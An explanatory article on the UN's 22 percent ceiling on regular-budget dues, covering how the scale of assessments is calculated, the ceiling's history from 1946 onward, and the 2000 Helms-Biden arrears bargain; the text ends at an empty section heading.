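# The 22 percent ceiling on UN dues and the leverage of its largest payers

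## How does the UN divide its budget, and what does the ceiling change?

The United Nations pays for its core work out of a regular budget, which its 193 member states must fund. Their obligatory payments are called assessed contributions, as opposed to the voluntary contributions that fund many UN programmes. Every three years the General Assembly sets the percentage each member owes in a table called the scale of assessments. The percentages are based on capacity to pay, so they follow national income, with relief for poor and indebted states. They are also subject to a ceiling. Since 2001 no member has owed more than 22 percent of the regular budget, whatever the size of its economy. The ceiling was 25 percent until a decision in December 2000 lowered it.

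The UN's regular budget is small by the standards of national governments. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, puts it at $3.45 billion for 2026. Members are billed somewhat less than that in total because credits are deducted from their bills. Poland, whose share is 0.831 percent, paid $26.5 million for 2026, according to the United Nations (2026) payment record, so each percentage point of share costs about $32 million a year.

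### Who sets the scale

The UN Charter leaves the division of expenses to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. The Committee on Contributions, a technical body of 18 members, advises on the shares. It meets for three to four weeks a year, usually in June, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. Governments then negotiate over its report in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's committee for administration and budget, before the Assembly makes the final decision. The Security Council has no say, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget is also the Biggest* (2025), so its five permanent members cannot veto a scale they dislike.

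The current scale covers 2025 to 2027. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 in the resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (United Nations, 2024). Under the Assembly's rules, a scale stands for at least three years unless members' relative capacity to pay has clearly changed substantially.

The Committee must work strictly from reliable, verifiable and comparable data. The 22 percent ceiling cannot be derived from data, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) treats it as a choice for the Assembly. Because the Assembly had given it no recent guidance on method, the Committee applied the existing formula, whose elements date from the 2001–2003 scale, to new income figures and published the result "for information". Six months later the Assembly adopted the same shares for the largest payers, to the third decimal place.

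### From national income to a percentage

The calculation starts from gross national income, the total that a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The UN's statisticians run the whole calculation twice, once with each country's average income over three years and once with its average over six, and then average the two results. For the current scale the periods are 2020–2022 and 2017–2022, so members' dues in 2027 will still be based on incomes at least five years old.

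Using both periods was a compromise reached in 2000 between governments that wanted a long period, which smooths out good and bad years, and those that wanted a short one, which follows the economy more closely. The statisticians told the Committee that no period is technically better than another, and that the choice of period affects the outcome more than any other element of the method.

The statisticians then convert incomes to US dollars at market exchange rates, so a stronger dollar by itself raises the American share of world income. The Committee departs from market rates only where they badly distort a country's income. For 2025–2027 it reviewed seven currencies and replaced the market rate for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela in some or all of the years. After this first stage, the United States had 24.976 percent of the members' combined income, China 18.448, Japan 5.500 and Germany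 4.521.

The statisticians next apply debt relief, subtracting 12.5 percent of total external debt per year from the income of each country below the World Bank's threshold for high-income economies. This rate assumes that a country repays its debt in eight years, though the actual average is now about nine and a half. The adjustment helps 121 members but moves only 0.766 percentage points of the scale. Other members' shares rise a little because total income has shrunk while their own incomes have not changed. This raised the American share to 25.283 percent. Some Committee members objected that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that are large lenders.

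The low per capita income adjustment moves ten times as much, 7.897 points. It applies to every country whose income per person is below the average for the whole UN membership, which was $11,897 for the three-year period and $11,473 for the six-year one. If *y* is the country's income per person after debt relief and *T* is the average, then

new share = old share × [1 − 0.8 × (1 − *y*/*T*)]

The 0.8 is the "80 percent" in descriptions of the method. In the Committee's example, the average income is $5,000 per person and a country's is $1,000. The country is 80 percent below the average, and 80 percent of 80 percent is 64 percent, so its share falls by 64 percent. This step reduced India's share from 3.112 percent to 1.052 percent. Countries above the average absorb these reductions in proportion to their incomes, which raised Japan's share from 5.568 percent to 6.595 percent.

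Where to set the line remains in dispute. Critics on the Committee pointed out that 106 of the 133 countries receiving this relief, based on the six-year period, were middle-income countries. Defenders replied that a world average reflects economic reality, and that countries that rise above it lose the discount and start paying for others.

The UN then applies two small limits. The first is a floor of 0.001 percent, which came to $31,509 for the regular budget in 2024 and raised the dues of 14 members. The second is a cap of 0.01 percent for each of the least developed countries, an official UN category of very poor states. The cap lowers the shares of eight countries by a total of 0.219 percentage points, mostly because Bangladesh's share drops from 0.168 percent to 0.010 percent. The other members, again except the United States, absorb those points in proportion to their own shares.

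### The ceiling step

Before the last step, the United States therefore had an uncapped share of 25.283 percent in the official tables. The ceiling cut this to 22 percent. Because the total budget stays the same, the rule spreads the remaining 3.283 points over the other members in proportion to their existing shares, exempting only countries at the floor and those at the limit for least developed countries. At $32 million a point, the ceiling saves the United States about $105 million a year.

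Japan's share rose from 6.614 to 6.930 percent, adding roughly $10 million a year to its dues, and Germany's rose from 5.431 to 5.692 percent, adding a little over $8 million. Poorer states also paid for part of the American reduction. India's share rose from 1.055 to 1.106 percent, despite the large discount it received one step earlier.

Spreading the 3.283 points pro rata over the other members, which held some 74.6 points between them, should have raised each share by about 4.4 percent. Instead, the shares of Japan, Germany and India rose by 4.8 percent, and China's by only 3.3 percent, from 19.374 to 20.004. This is probably because the scale averages a three-year and a six-year calculation. If China reached 22 percent in the three-year calculation and the ceiling held it there, its six-year result must have been about 18.0 to give an average of 20.004. The points China shed in the three-year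 calculation would have gone to the remaining members, and on that assumption their increase does come out at 4.8 percent. The Committee, however, wrote that only one country has benefited from the ceiling.

The official uncapped share of 25.283 percent understates what the United States would owe without a ceiling, because the capped state takes on none of the points that the low-income adjustment frees up. This exemption makes sense while the ceiling exists. If the United States took on some of those points, the ceiling would remove them again and spread them over all the other members, and India would end up paying for part of its own discount. Without a ceiling, the United States would share the cost of the low-income relief with the other countries above the average. A rough calculation from the same tables puts its share at about 28 percent, and Japan's at about 6.2 percent instead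 of 6.9. The ceiling would then be worth around six points to the United States, nearly twice the official figure.

The effect of the ceiling depends on the size of the American economy relative to the rest of the world, measured in dollars. According to the United Nations committee's series, the ceiling shifted 8.467 percentage points of the budget from the United States to other members in the 2007–2009 scale, but only 0.762 points in 2016–2018, when the official uncapped share was less than 23 percent. The shift has grown in every scale since then but remains below its 2007–2009 level. The ceiling stayed at 22 percent throughout.

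In October 2025, Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, complained that the member owing more than half of all unpaid dues also "uniquely benefits from the maximum ceiling", according to a UN meeting record.

High-income countries have a different complaint. Japan and Germany each owe a share of the budget about 26 percent larger than their share of world income, mostly because of the low-income step. Some Committee members have therefore proposed a second cap, which would keep any country's share of the budget from exceeding its share of world income by more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent. Opponents answered that this would cancel out the relief for poorer states, and they wanted any such protection to go to developing countries, whose rates had been rising. The Committee left the question open in 2024 and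 did so again in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* summary of that year's session. The Assembly has asked for recommendations on the method by late 2027, in time for the next scale.

### What the largest payers owe

The seven largest shares of the regular budget are below, in percent, with each country's position at earlier stages and its rate for peacekeeping.

| Member | Share of members' income | Before the ceiling | Regular budget, 2025–2027 | Peacekeeping, 2026 |
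|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 22.000 | 26.14 |
| China | 18.448 | 19.374 | 20.004 | 23.77 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.614 | 6.930 | 6.93 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 5.431 | 5.692 | 5.69 |
| United Kingdom | 3.170 | 3.808 | 3.991 | 4.74 |
| France | 3.064 | 3.682 | 3.858 | 4.58 |
| Italy | 2.234 | 2.685 | 2.813 | 2.81 |

The United States and China, the two largest payers, together owe 42.004 percent, and Japan, the third, owes less than 7. In the previous scale China owed 15.254 percent and Japan 8.033, so the gap between them has grown from about 7 points to 13. Without the ceiling step, the two largest payers would have owed about 44.7 percent on the official figures. The ceiling lowers their combined share slightly, but it shifts much of the reduction in the US bill to the next few payers, including China.

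Peacekeeping has its own scale and a larger budget, $5.1 billion for 2026–2027 according to United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. The 22 percent ceiling does not limit what a member owes towards this budget. The peacekeeping scale starts from the regular one and sorts members into levels, mostly by income. The richest pay their regular rate, while others get discounts that reach 80 percent for most developing countries and 90 percent for the least developed. The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) cover the shortfall in proportion to their regular shares. In 2026 this surcharge raises each of their rates by about 19 percent, based on figures in the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024). The United States therefore owes about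 26 percent of peacekeeping costs, China about 24 percent, and the five together nearly 62 percent. Members can still bargain for lower rates. For 2025–2027, the Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia obtained a special discount of 7.5 percent, which the permanent members cover.

### When a member does not pay

Members have 30 days to pay their regular budget dues, and arrears are assessed contributions that are due and unpaid. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control. In June 2024, Afghanistan and Venezuela had lost their votes under this rule, while Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, and Somalia had also reached the threshold but kept their votes by exemption. Article 19 applies only to voting in the Assembly,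 so a permanent member that fell two years behind would still have its seat and its veto in the Security Council.

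## Why did the UN begin to cap its largest payer?

The United States asked for a ceiling at the General Assembly's first session, in 1946. The war had ruined many other large economies, so a scale based only on national income would have charged the United States 49.89 percent of the budget. Senator Arthur Vandenberg told the Fifth Committee that his government thought no member should pay more than 25 percent, but would accept 33.33 percent because of the wartime destruction. The Assembly settled on 39.89 percent, and the other members covered the ten-point difference. Yugoslavia's delegate recounted most of this a quarter of a century later, in a debate recorded by the United Nations (1972), when the United States was again asking for a 25 percent ceiling.

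Meanwhile, the Assembly had lowered the limit in stages. Decisions in 1948 and 1952 brought it to a third, and a resolution in 1957 brought it to 30 percent, on the grounds that new members had joined since 1954. In practice, 30 percent was more of a target than a rule. The United States still owed about 31.5 percent in 1972, a delay that Ghana's delegate blamed on the state of the world economy. That may be why short histories tend to leave out the 30 percent limit. *Holbrooke Gets High-Fives For Dues Reductions* (Lobe, 2001), for example, goes from 39 percent to 33 and then straight to 25.

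### The 1972 cut and who paid for it

The American draft of 1972 proposed that no member should pay more than 25 percent of the regular budget, that the new limit should apply as soon as possible, and that no other member's percentage should rise as a consequence. The last promise made the draft much easier to vote for. It also meant that the 6.5 percentage points the United States wanted to shed could come only from the dues of new members and from the increases that countries with growing economies would face anyway at the next three-yearly review. The Americans were mainly waiting for West and East Germany to join, which they did in September 1973, in time for the 1974–1976 scale.

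Cuba's delegate objected that the promise was hollow. He argued that everyone's share should fall when new members join, so giving the whole reduction to one country amounts to charging the others more. He was right about the arithmetic. Suppose new members pay 8 percent of the budget. If all the old members benefit in proportion, the American share falls from 31.5 percent to about 29, and the combined share of the other old members from 68.5 to about 63. If the American share is cut to 25 percent first, the others' share falls only to 67. Nobody's percentage has gone up, but the others together pay about four points more than they would have without the new ceiling.

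The cut also helped some rich countries besides the United States. A rule at the time barred any member's dues per head from exceeding those of the largest contributor, so each reduction for the United States lowered the limit on what other wealthy states could owe. Yugoslavia called it a paradox that highly developed countries gained this way.

The Fifth Committee approved the draft on 1 December 1972 by 67 votes to 30, with 32 abstentions, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Twelve days later the full Assembly adopted the 25 percent ceiling by 81 to 27, with 22 abstentions. The United Nations voting record shows that both rich and poor countries voted in favour, including Japan, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Chad, Haiti and Upper Volta. China, India, Nigeria and the Soviet Union voted against.

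Some of the poorest members were more worried about the minimum share, which was then 0.04 percent, forty times today's floor. Very small economies had to pay more than their incomes justified. Afghanistan, Haiti, Lesotho, Somalia, Yemen and Zaire proposed halving the minimum. According to a United Nations record of the same debate, the preamble of their draft noted the adjustments already made to the ceiling. The Assembly had changed the scale for its richest member, so it could presumably do the same for its poorest.

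### Equality, dependence and the legislature

American officials in the early 1970s argued for a cap partly on grounds of equality. The US State Department wrote in its *Telegram From the Department of State*, sent to the US mission at the UN, that dues in an organisation of "ostensible equals" should start from that equality. Taken literally, this would mean a flat fee of about 0.76 percent of the budget for each of the 132 members in 1972. The department did not propose a flat fee. It expected the criteria to take account of the privileges of the Security Council's permanent members and the advantages of hosting an international organisation.

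The United States was both a permanent member and the host, and Cuba emphasized the benefits of hosting. The Cuban delegate estimated that the UN and the diplomats around it spent $225 million a year in New York, four times the $56 million that the United States had paid towards the regular budget in 1971. He multiplied that spending by four to estimate its effect on American national income. That multiplier looks high, and spending is not profit, but hosting the UN still made it awkward for the United States to appeal to equality.

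The argument from dependence is stronger, because it does not require anyone to agree on what is fair. If one state supplies a third of the budget, the organisation cannot easily replace the money when that state stops paying, and everyone involved knows this. Richard Holbrooke, then US ambassador to the UN, made a similar argument in October 1999, when he asked the Fifth Committee for a ceiling of 22 percent. He warned against relying too heavily on any single member or handful of members, according to the United Nations' *Delegations Stress Transparency* (1999). The warning about a handful also applies to the current scale, in which two members owe 42 percent.

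How much a cap reduces the UN's dependence on a payer also depends on whether the payer returns the savings as voluntary contributions. The Lodge Commission, a US presidential commission, had recommended gradually lowering the American share to 25 percent, provided that the United States raised its voluntary contributions to UN programmes by at least as much as each cut. This would have protected the UN system's income but left it just as reliant on American money, with less of that money guaranteed, because a government can stop a voluntary contribution without breaking any obligation. In 1972 the United States promised only that its request did not apply to voluntary programmes.

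The other main argument for a cap is that it makes national legislatures less likely to refuse to pay. Each member has one vote, so a majority of states that pay very little can approve a budget against the wishes of the state that pays most. The Assembly can then bill Washington, but only Congress can appropriate the money. A lower share reduces the amount a country owes toward a budget it opposed.

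At a January 2001 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *A Report on the United Nations Reforms* (2001), then-Senator Joe Biden said that he would have preferred to pay the American arrears without conditions and then fight for reform, but that the Senate was never going to provide the money without "strings attached". He expected lower rates to help sustain support for the UN in Congress. That forecast could be correct even if the lower rate was unfair. Lowering the rate for this reason also creates a poor incentive, because the legislature least willing to pay gets the discount.

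### The objection from capacity to pay

Yugoslavia's delegate called the maximum contribution the "very negation" of capacity to pay. Cuba estimated that the American share in 1972 would have been 38.4 percent without a ceiling, so other members, including poor ones, had been covering about seven points a year for the richest country in the world. Cuba also called the draft's reference to "any one Member State" misleading, because it would be a long time before a second country was rich enough to benefit. In 2024 the United States was still the only beneficiary, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Liquidity Crisis* (2024).

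The ceiling stayed at 25 percent through the 1990s. In December 1997 the Fifth Committee kept it for the 1998–2000 scale but agreed to consider reopening the scale early, based partly on how well members were paying, according to the United Nations' *Approves Nine Draft Texts at Conclusion of Work of Main Segment* (1997). This looks like an offer to the United States to discuss its rate once it had paid its debts.

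When Holbrooke made his request two years later, the United States was still in arrears, and none of the other speakers that afternoon supported him. Finland, speaking for the European Union, wanted to keep the 25 percent ceiling. Guyana, for the Group of 77 and China, said that 25 percent already departed from the principle of capacity to pay. South Africa, for the Non-Aligned Movement, rejected any unilateral change to the scale, including a lower ceiling. South Korea warned that a cut would worsen an already serious deviation, Brazil opposed ceilings on principle, and Cuba wanted to abolish this one.

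China's delegate went further and questioned the American motive. He said that blaming the UN's financial crisis on the method for calculating dues was just an excuse for not paying. China was also defending its own discount, since some members wanted to exclude the Security Council's permanent members from the relief for low-income countries.

Uganda, speaking also for Kenya and Tanzania, said that the entire membership was subsidising the United States. As a compromise, it proposed that if the Assembly lowered the ceiling, only the major developed countries should make up the difference. This would have spared poor states the extra dues while still reducing the UN's dependence on its largest payer. The current method has no such exemption for developing countries.

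One reply to the objection is that departures from a pure income scale are normal. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Schaefer (2026) pointed out that more than two-thirds of members get reductions that take their dues below their share of world income. But most of those reductions go to countries with low incomes or heavy debts, and they are part of what the UN means by capacity to pay. The ceiling reduces a country's dues because its economy is large. That can be worth doing to protect the organisation, but it is hard to defend as a better measure of what the United States can afford.

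The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a ceiling is fairer, but not against the argument that the UN should limit its dependence on one payer. If dependence is the reason for a cap, though, 25 percent is an odd choice, because an organisation that loses a quarter of its income is still in serious trouble.

### Palme's much lower ceiling

In *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden*, delivered at the UN's fortieth anniversary session on 21 October 1985, Palme (1985) criticised governments that withheld assessed contributions for political reasons. He then mentioned "ideas" for reducing the maximum share. He said a more even distribution would better reflect the fact that the UN belonged to all nations and would make it less dependent on any single member. He added that the other members would have to pay somewhat more, and that Sweden was ready to discuss it.

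Many later accounts attach a figure to this speech. The Global Policy Forum's *Background & History*, by a New York group that followed UN finances, says Palme proposed a cut from 25 percent to 10. The news agency IPS also gives 10 percent, but its source is James Paul, who ran Global Policy Forum for almost two decades, so this is probably the same account repeated. Transcend's *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* gives 10 to 12 percent. The prepared text of the speech contains no number. Palme may have named one on the day or on another occasion, but 10 percent is best treated as the figure people later associated with him.

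The American reply is also known mainly from secondhand accounts. Global Policy Forum writes that Secretary of State George Shultz rejected the idea "out of hand". Transcend writes that the United States feared losing its leverage, while European governments balked, presumably at the extra cost. Neither cites an American document, so they are weak evidence about motive.

US actions in those months are better evidence. A country that pays a quarter of the budget and has one vote can ask for a smaller bill or for more votes, and Congress had asked for more votes. In August 1985, two months before Palme spoke, it demanded that the UN and its agencies replace one vote per country with voting weighted by contributions on all financial matters, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Hands on the U.N. Throat* reported. Congress would withhold part of the American dues until that happened. The Heritage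 Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*, written in support of cuts, states explicitly that the purpose was to gain a say of perhaps as much as 25 percent, in proportion to the American share of the budget, rather than to reduce that share.

According to Global Policy Forum, the United States paid $124 million of the $198 million it owed to the regular budget in 1985. With a ceiling of 10 percent instead of 25, its bill would have been about $79 million. It could have paid $45 million less than it did and owed nothing at the end of the year. A government that only wanted to save money should have accepted the lower ceiling.

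The administration may also have refused because it worried about prestige, or about losing control of UN spending once other countries were paying for more of it. The second worry is also about influence, and the administration's next steps suggest the same concern. US officials said Congress had dictated the budget cuts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No more \`benign neglect'*, but American diplomats also used the unpaid money to bargain. They wanted weighted voting and settled for a practice of adopting budgets by consensus, which gave the United States something close to a veto. In Global Policy Forum's account, they promised to pay off the arrears in return, and the other members reluctantly agreed in December 1986. Two years later the United States owed a record $308 million, 78 percent of all regular budget arrears.

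With a share of 10 percent, the United States would have had much less to withhold, and the other members could more easily have covered the gap and kept their voting rules. Washington therefore probably valued its large share partly as a source of influence, even while it complained about the cost. Its requests in 1946, 1957 and 1972 show that it wanted to pay less, but within limits. When it next sought a lower ceiling, in the 1990s, it asked for 22 percent, which still left it the largest payer.

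## What was traded in the 2000 Helms-Biden bargain, and was it kept?

At the start of 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. *United Nations: Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears* (1999) reports that, by the UN's count, the United States owed $1,294 million in arrears for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the international tribunals. The debt had been about as large in earlier years. But the level of arrears at which a member loses its vote under Article 19 depends on its recent bills, and the American bills must have fallen enough to bring that level close to the existing debt.

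The US government accepted only part of this debt and refused to pay $472 million, a little over a third, for legislative and policy reasons. One reason was a 1994 law that limited US payments to 25 percent of the cost of UN peacekeeping. Senator Bob Dole led the bipartisan effort for the limit, a Democratic Congress passed it and President Clinton signed it, as Senator Jesse Helms recalled in the Congressional Record (2001). The UN went on charging about 31 percent, so for every $1 billion of peacekeeping it billed the United States about $310 million, received $250 million and recorded the other $60 million as arrears. Helms insisted that the United States did not owe this money. The UN's position was that the General Assembly sets the bills and a national law cannot reduce them.

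Withholding dues had also begun to weaken US influence at the UN, so both sides had reasons to settle. In 1996 the other members voted the United States off the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small elected body that reviews the UN's budgets. When Holbrooke took up his post in September 1999, the United States was again weeks from losing its vote in the General Assembly. He later told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the arrears had affected every part of American work at the UN.

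### Three payments and their conditions

Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, and Biden, its senior Democrat, started work on a settlement in 1997. By then the State Department was unhappy with the way Congress was using the arrears, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform*. The debt kept growing even though the UN had adopted many of the reforms that Congress required, and officials argued that the refusal to pay was making further reforms harder to get. That is plausible, because the UN had little reason to concede more if the United States kept withholding money after getting much of what it asked for.

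The Helms-Biden law, which Congress passed in late 1999, attached a sum of money to each set of demands. It promised $926 million in total, with $819 million in new money and a $107 million credit against the American debt, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

| Payment | Main conditions | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | No UN sovereignty over the United States, no UN taxes, standing army or borrowing, and no interest on arrears | December 1999 |
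| $582 million, including the $107 million credit | A ceiling of 22 percent on the regular budget and 25 percent on peacekeeping | Autumn 2001, after Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition |
| $244 million | Mostly management reforms | In part by April 2003 |

The conditions on the $100 million were easy to meet, since most prohibited things the UN was not doing. That payment arrived in December 1999 and presumably helped save the American vote. The $244 million depended largely on better management, including budgets built around expected results, a code of conduct and stricter staff evaluation. Congress also demanded that the United States regain its seat on the advisory committee, which it did in 1999.

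The conditions on the $582 million were the hardest to meet because only the other member governments, not the UN's own staff, could agree to take over part of the American bill.

### From no support to consensus

When Holbrooke asked the Fifth Committee for a 22 percent ceiling in October 1999, no other speaker supported him. On 23 December 2000, the Assembly adopted that ceiling without a vote.

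The previous cut was much easier to arrange because new members covered the difference. In 2000 the existing members had to absorb all three percentage points themselves while the US economy was booming. Holbrooke acknowledged that many poorer countries detested the idea.

Holbrooke used the law to strengthen his position. Throughout the talks, his delegation told other governments that it could not promise Congress would pay any of the arrears unless they met the law's exact terms. An ambassador who controlled the money could have settled for less, but Holbrooke could truthfully say that he did not.

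The lobbying was also unusually extensive. Holbrooke held more than 300 meetings with other ambassadors in a year, his team held over 500 more, and Washington sent over 800 cables instructing its embassies to press governments in their capitals. The delegation kept a daily log of each of the 189 members' positions, who decided them, and what it would take to change them. Over 100 members of Congress visited the UN during the year. Helms and Biden met most of the UN ambassadors, which probably made the promise of payment more believable, because the senators were among the people who would have to keep it.

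Several late arguments nearly prevented the agreement. One was over how many years of income data the scale should use, a "tiny detail" that Holbrooke said almost brought the whole effort down. One ambassador described the last 48 hours as "a cross between a slumber party and a torture chamber". Singapore's delegate said afterwards that there had been a great deal of bruising and that others had tried to change his country's position too, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Draft Texts on Scale of Assessments, Peacekeeping Finance* (2000).

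### Ted Turner's $34 million

The three percentage points were worth about $34 million a year, a small sum for the governments involved. But by December most of the major contributors had fixed their budgets for 2001. Holbrooke said that Germany, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea wanted to help but had not budgeted for higher dues.

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered to pay the difference for one year. He gave the money to the US State Department to pass on to the UN, on condition that the members reached a deal. The UN would bill the United States at 22 percent from January 2001, but the other members would not feel the full effect until 2002. Holbrooke called the arrangement a "creative ambiguity". The Assembly's resolution does not mention Turner. It records that the United States had decided to pay an extra 3 percent of the total assessed on members in 2001, and it credits that amount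 to other countries' bills.

The Assembly did not divide the gift in proportion to dues. Brazil received the largest credit, 0.529 points, or about $6 million, according to the annex to the UN resolution. South Korea received 0.410 points, or about $4.6 million. Together the two countries owed 4 percent of the regular budget and received 31 percent of the gift. Japan, Canada and Norway took nothing. Canada's delegate said that Australia and New Zealand had also given up their shares, but the annex lists small credits for both.

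The gift delayed the increases but did not reduce them. With its credit from the gift, South Korea effectively paid 1.318 percent of the regular budget in 2001. In 2002 its share was 1.866 percent, over 40 percent more. Holbrooke told the Senate that he did not want the gift to set a precedent, though he thought the deal had needed it.

### Who paid more

New income figures changed countries' shares of UN dues at the same time as the ceiling fell, so the three-percentage-point cut in the US share caused only part of other countries' increases.

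South Korea, which was also giving up its discount on peacekeeping, accepted the largest increase in dollars, spread over several years. China's share of the regular budget rose by 54 percent, to 1.541 percent, and its peacekeeping dues rose by more than 60 percent. Because China started from such a low share, the regular budget increase was only around $6 million a year. Japan's share fell to 19.6 percent, which Holbrooke said was its first reduction since it joined the UN.

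Russia made the most unusual concession. It had been paying 1.08 percent, and because its economy had shrunk, the formula would have reduced this to 0.64 percent. Russia agreed to pay 1.2 percent instead. The scale lists its share at exactly 1.200 percent in each of the three years, while the shares of other large payers, such as France and Germany, change slightly from year to year. This suggests that negotiators chose the Russian figure. The extra 0.56 points were worth over $6 million a year, nearly a fifth of the US reduction. Holbrooke told the senators that the deal would have been impossible if Russia had taken the reduction it was entitled to.

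China's delegate said that about 70 countries, most of them developing, faced higher rates under the new arrangements. Brazil complained that distorted economic data had inflated its share and said it could not fully endorse the resolution. Chile said the increase in its dues would have been reason enough to stay out of the consensus.

Members that objected to the lower ceiling gave similar reasons for accepting it. Canada called it a distortion of capacity to pay, "but a politically necessary one". Venezuela considered it the lesser of many evils. Cuba called the American conduct blackmail but joined the consensus, hoping other members were right that this was the only way to avoid more damage to the UN. The American threat to leave its debts unpaid worked partly because other members valued the UN and wanted to protect it.

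Australia's delegate, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, said that the ceiling was a political element of the scale and that lowering it "involved a bargain" in which the largest contributor would pay its arrears, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Approves New Scale of Assessments* (2000).

### Why peacekeeping stopped at 28 percent

The law's other condition for the $582 million was a cut in the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25 percent, which Holbrooke did not obtain. The share was due to be about 31.4 percent in 2001, and UN members agreed to lower it to 28.15 percent for the first half of the year and about 27.6 percent from July.

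The main obstacle was the amount of money. Peacekeeping costs had doubled in a few years, and negotiators were working with a possible budget of $3 billion. Moving 6.4 percentage points of that to other members would have cost them about $190 million a year, more than five times the cost of the lower regular budget ceiling.

The existing peacekeeping scale made this harder. The Assembly had devised it in 1973 for a single mission in the Sinai and then kept using it. Nearly all members still had the 80 or 90 percent discounts they received that year, however rich they had since become. A country that loses an 80 percent discount pays five times as much, or ten times as much if the budget has also doubled. Holbrooke said that reaching 25 percent in a single year would have meant increases of close to 1,000 percent for dozens of countries, which their parliaments would not have agreed to.

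UN members replaced the 1973 peacekeeping groups with ten levels tied mainly to income per person and phased in the changes. Twenty-nine countries accepted peacekeeping increases of 50 to 500 percent. Cyprus, Estonia, Hungary, Israel, Malta, Slovenia and South Korea agreed to give up all their discounts. China objected that from January to June 2001, before the new scale took effect, the other four permanent members of the Security Council would have to cover the American reduction. It blamed the developed countries for the delay.

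Holbrooke told the senators that the American rate would probably keep falling and be between 25 and 26 percent by 2004 if Switzerland joined the UN and the world economy stayed reasonably stable. In his written statement, he was more cautious and expected it to reach 25 percent in 2006 or 2007. Switzerland joined in 2002, but the American rate is still about 26.1 percent in 2026.

### Congress changes its own condition

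The State Department could not legally release the $582 million because the members had missed the 25 percent target. Helms could have treated this as a breach, but on 9 January 2001 he said that the UN had gone most of the way and that he would support a "technical change". His committee approved it by 18 votes to 0 on 7 February, and the Senate took it up the same day. The very short act that the U.S. Congress (2001) passed replaces "25 percent" with "28.15 percent" in two earlier laws.

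Even so, the change did not become law until President George W. Bush signed it on 5 October 2001, less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The United States' need for support at the UN after the attacks probably hastened it. By mid-November the United States had paid $575 million of its arrears, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). That matches the $100 million from 1999 plus the $475 million in cash that made up most of the $582 million.

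The record of the $244 million is less clear. The Congressional Research Service found that by April 2003 the United States had credited $712 million towards its debts to the UN and its peacekeeping operations. The first two payments account for $682 million of that, so about $30 million of the $244 million had reached the UN by then. The other $214 million was probably for separate organisations, since the law covered arrears to international organisations in general.

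Congress had relaxed its condition for paying old debts, but the 1994 limit on new peacekeeping payments was a separate law. Helms refused to repeal it, though he left room for a later arrangement with Biden. Colin Powell, the new Secretary of State, warned in a letter of 5 February 2001 that the limit would create about $77 million of new arrears in that fiscal year. He wanted Congress to change the limit immediately.

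Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican on the committee, thought this also raised a question of good faith. He suggested to Holbrooke that the other countries had negotiated expecting Congress to lift the limit. "They sure hoped so," Holbrooke replied, and Lugar said he thought it was more than a hope. Holbrooke had made no formal promise, because only Congress could change the law. But governments that had just agreed to pay more so that the United States would clear its debts could reasonably object when it immediately began to run up new ones.

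The bargain also left some old debts unsettled. Biden said he expected the United States never to pay the arrears it disputed. Holbrooke reported progress on only one category of these, connected with the UN's tax equalization fund, and said the talks over the scale of assessments had prevented a full settlement.

### The review clause and what came of it

The Assembly gave itself a way to respond if the United States failed to pay. Resolution 55/5 B fixed the method for calculating the scale, including the 22 percent ceiling, until 2006, subject to resolution 55/5 C. Under 55/5 C, the Assembly would review the position at the end of 2003 and, depending on "the status of ...", could take appropriate measures, including adjusting the ceiling.

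Delegates disagreed about how strong this protection was. Cuba's delegate believed the entire deal would lapse if Washington paid less than it had promised. The text is weaker than that, since it names no country or sum and does not say how large the arrears would have to be. The ceiling would not have returned to 25 percent unless the Assembly took a new decision, and by custom the Assembly settled budget questions by consensus, which the United States could refuse to join. A stronger clause would have restored the old ceiling on a fixed date unless the UN had received a stated amount.

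When the scale came up again in October 2003, many governments were unhappy with their new rates. Mexico's dues were set to rise by some 75 percent, which would make it the tenth-largest contributor. Japan asked why it should pay nearly a fifth of the UN's expenses when it was one of 191 members, according to a UN record of the debate. Cuba calculated that 84 percent of the countries with rising rates were developing countries.

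Few of them wanted to reopen the agreement, however. India said its rate was rising by nearly 25 percent and accepted this as the result of strong growth. It warned that a new debate on the method could be ruinous for the UN, according to the UN record of the following day's meeting. Trinidad and Tobago spoke of a delicate political balance. The United States, which had spent the 1990s trying to change the scale, now argued that the Assembly should leave it unchanged until 2006.

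On 23 December 2003, three years to the day after the original deal, the Assembly reaffirmed that the method would stay fixed until 2006. The resolution's operative text on the method contains no finding on whether the United States had paid enough, and nobody forced a decision on the point. When the Fifth Committee approved the draft, Cuba said that members should keep the main contributor's payment record in mind in future talks about the ceiling, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

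By then the United States had paid most of what the Helms-Biden law promised, so members had little reason to restore the 25 percent ceiling. Fear of reopening the scale probably mattered as much. Raising the ceiling would have lowered most other members' dues a little, but it would also have invited every dissatisfied government to demand its own changes. The 2003 review is therefore weak evidence of what the Assembly would have done if the United States had clearly defaulted.

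### What each side gained

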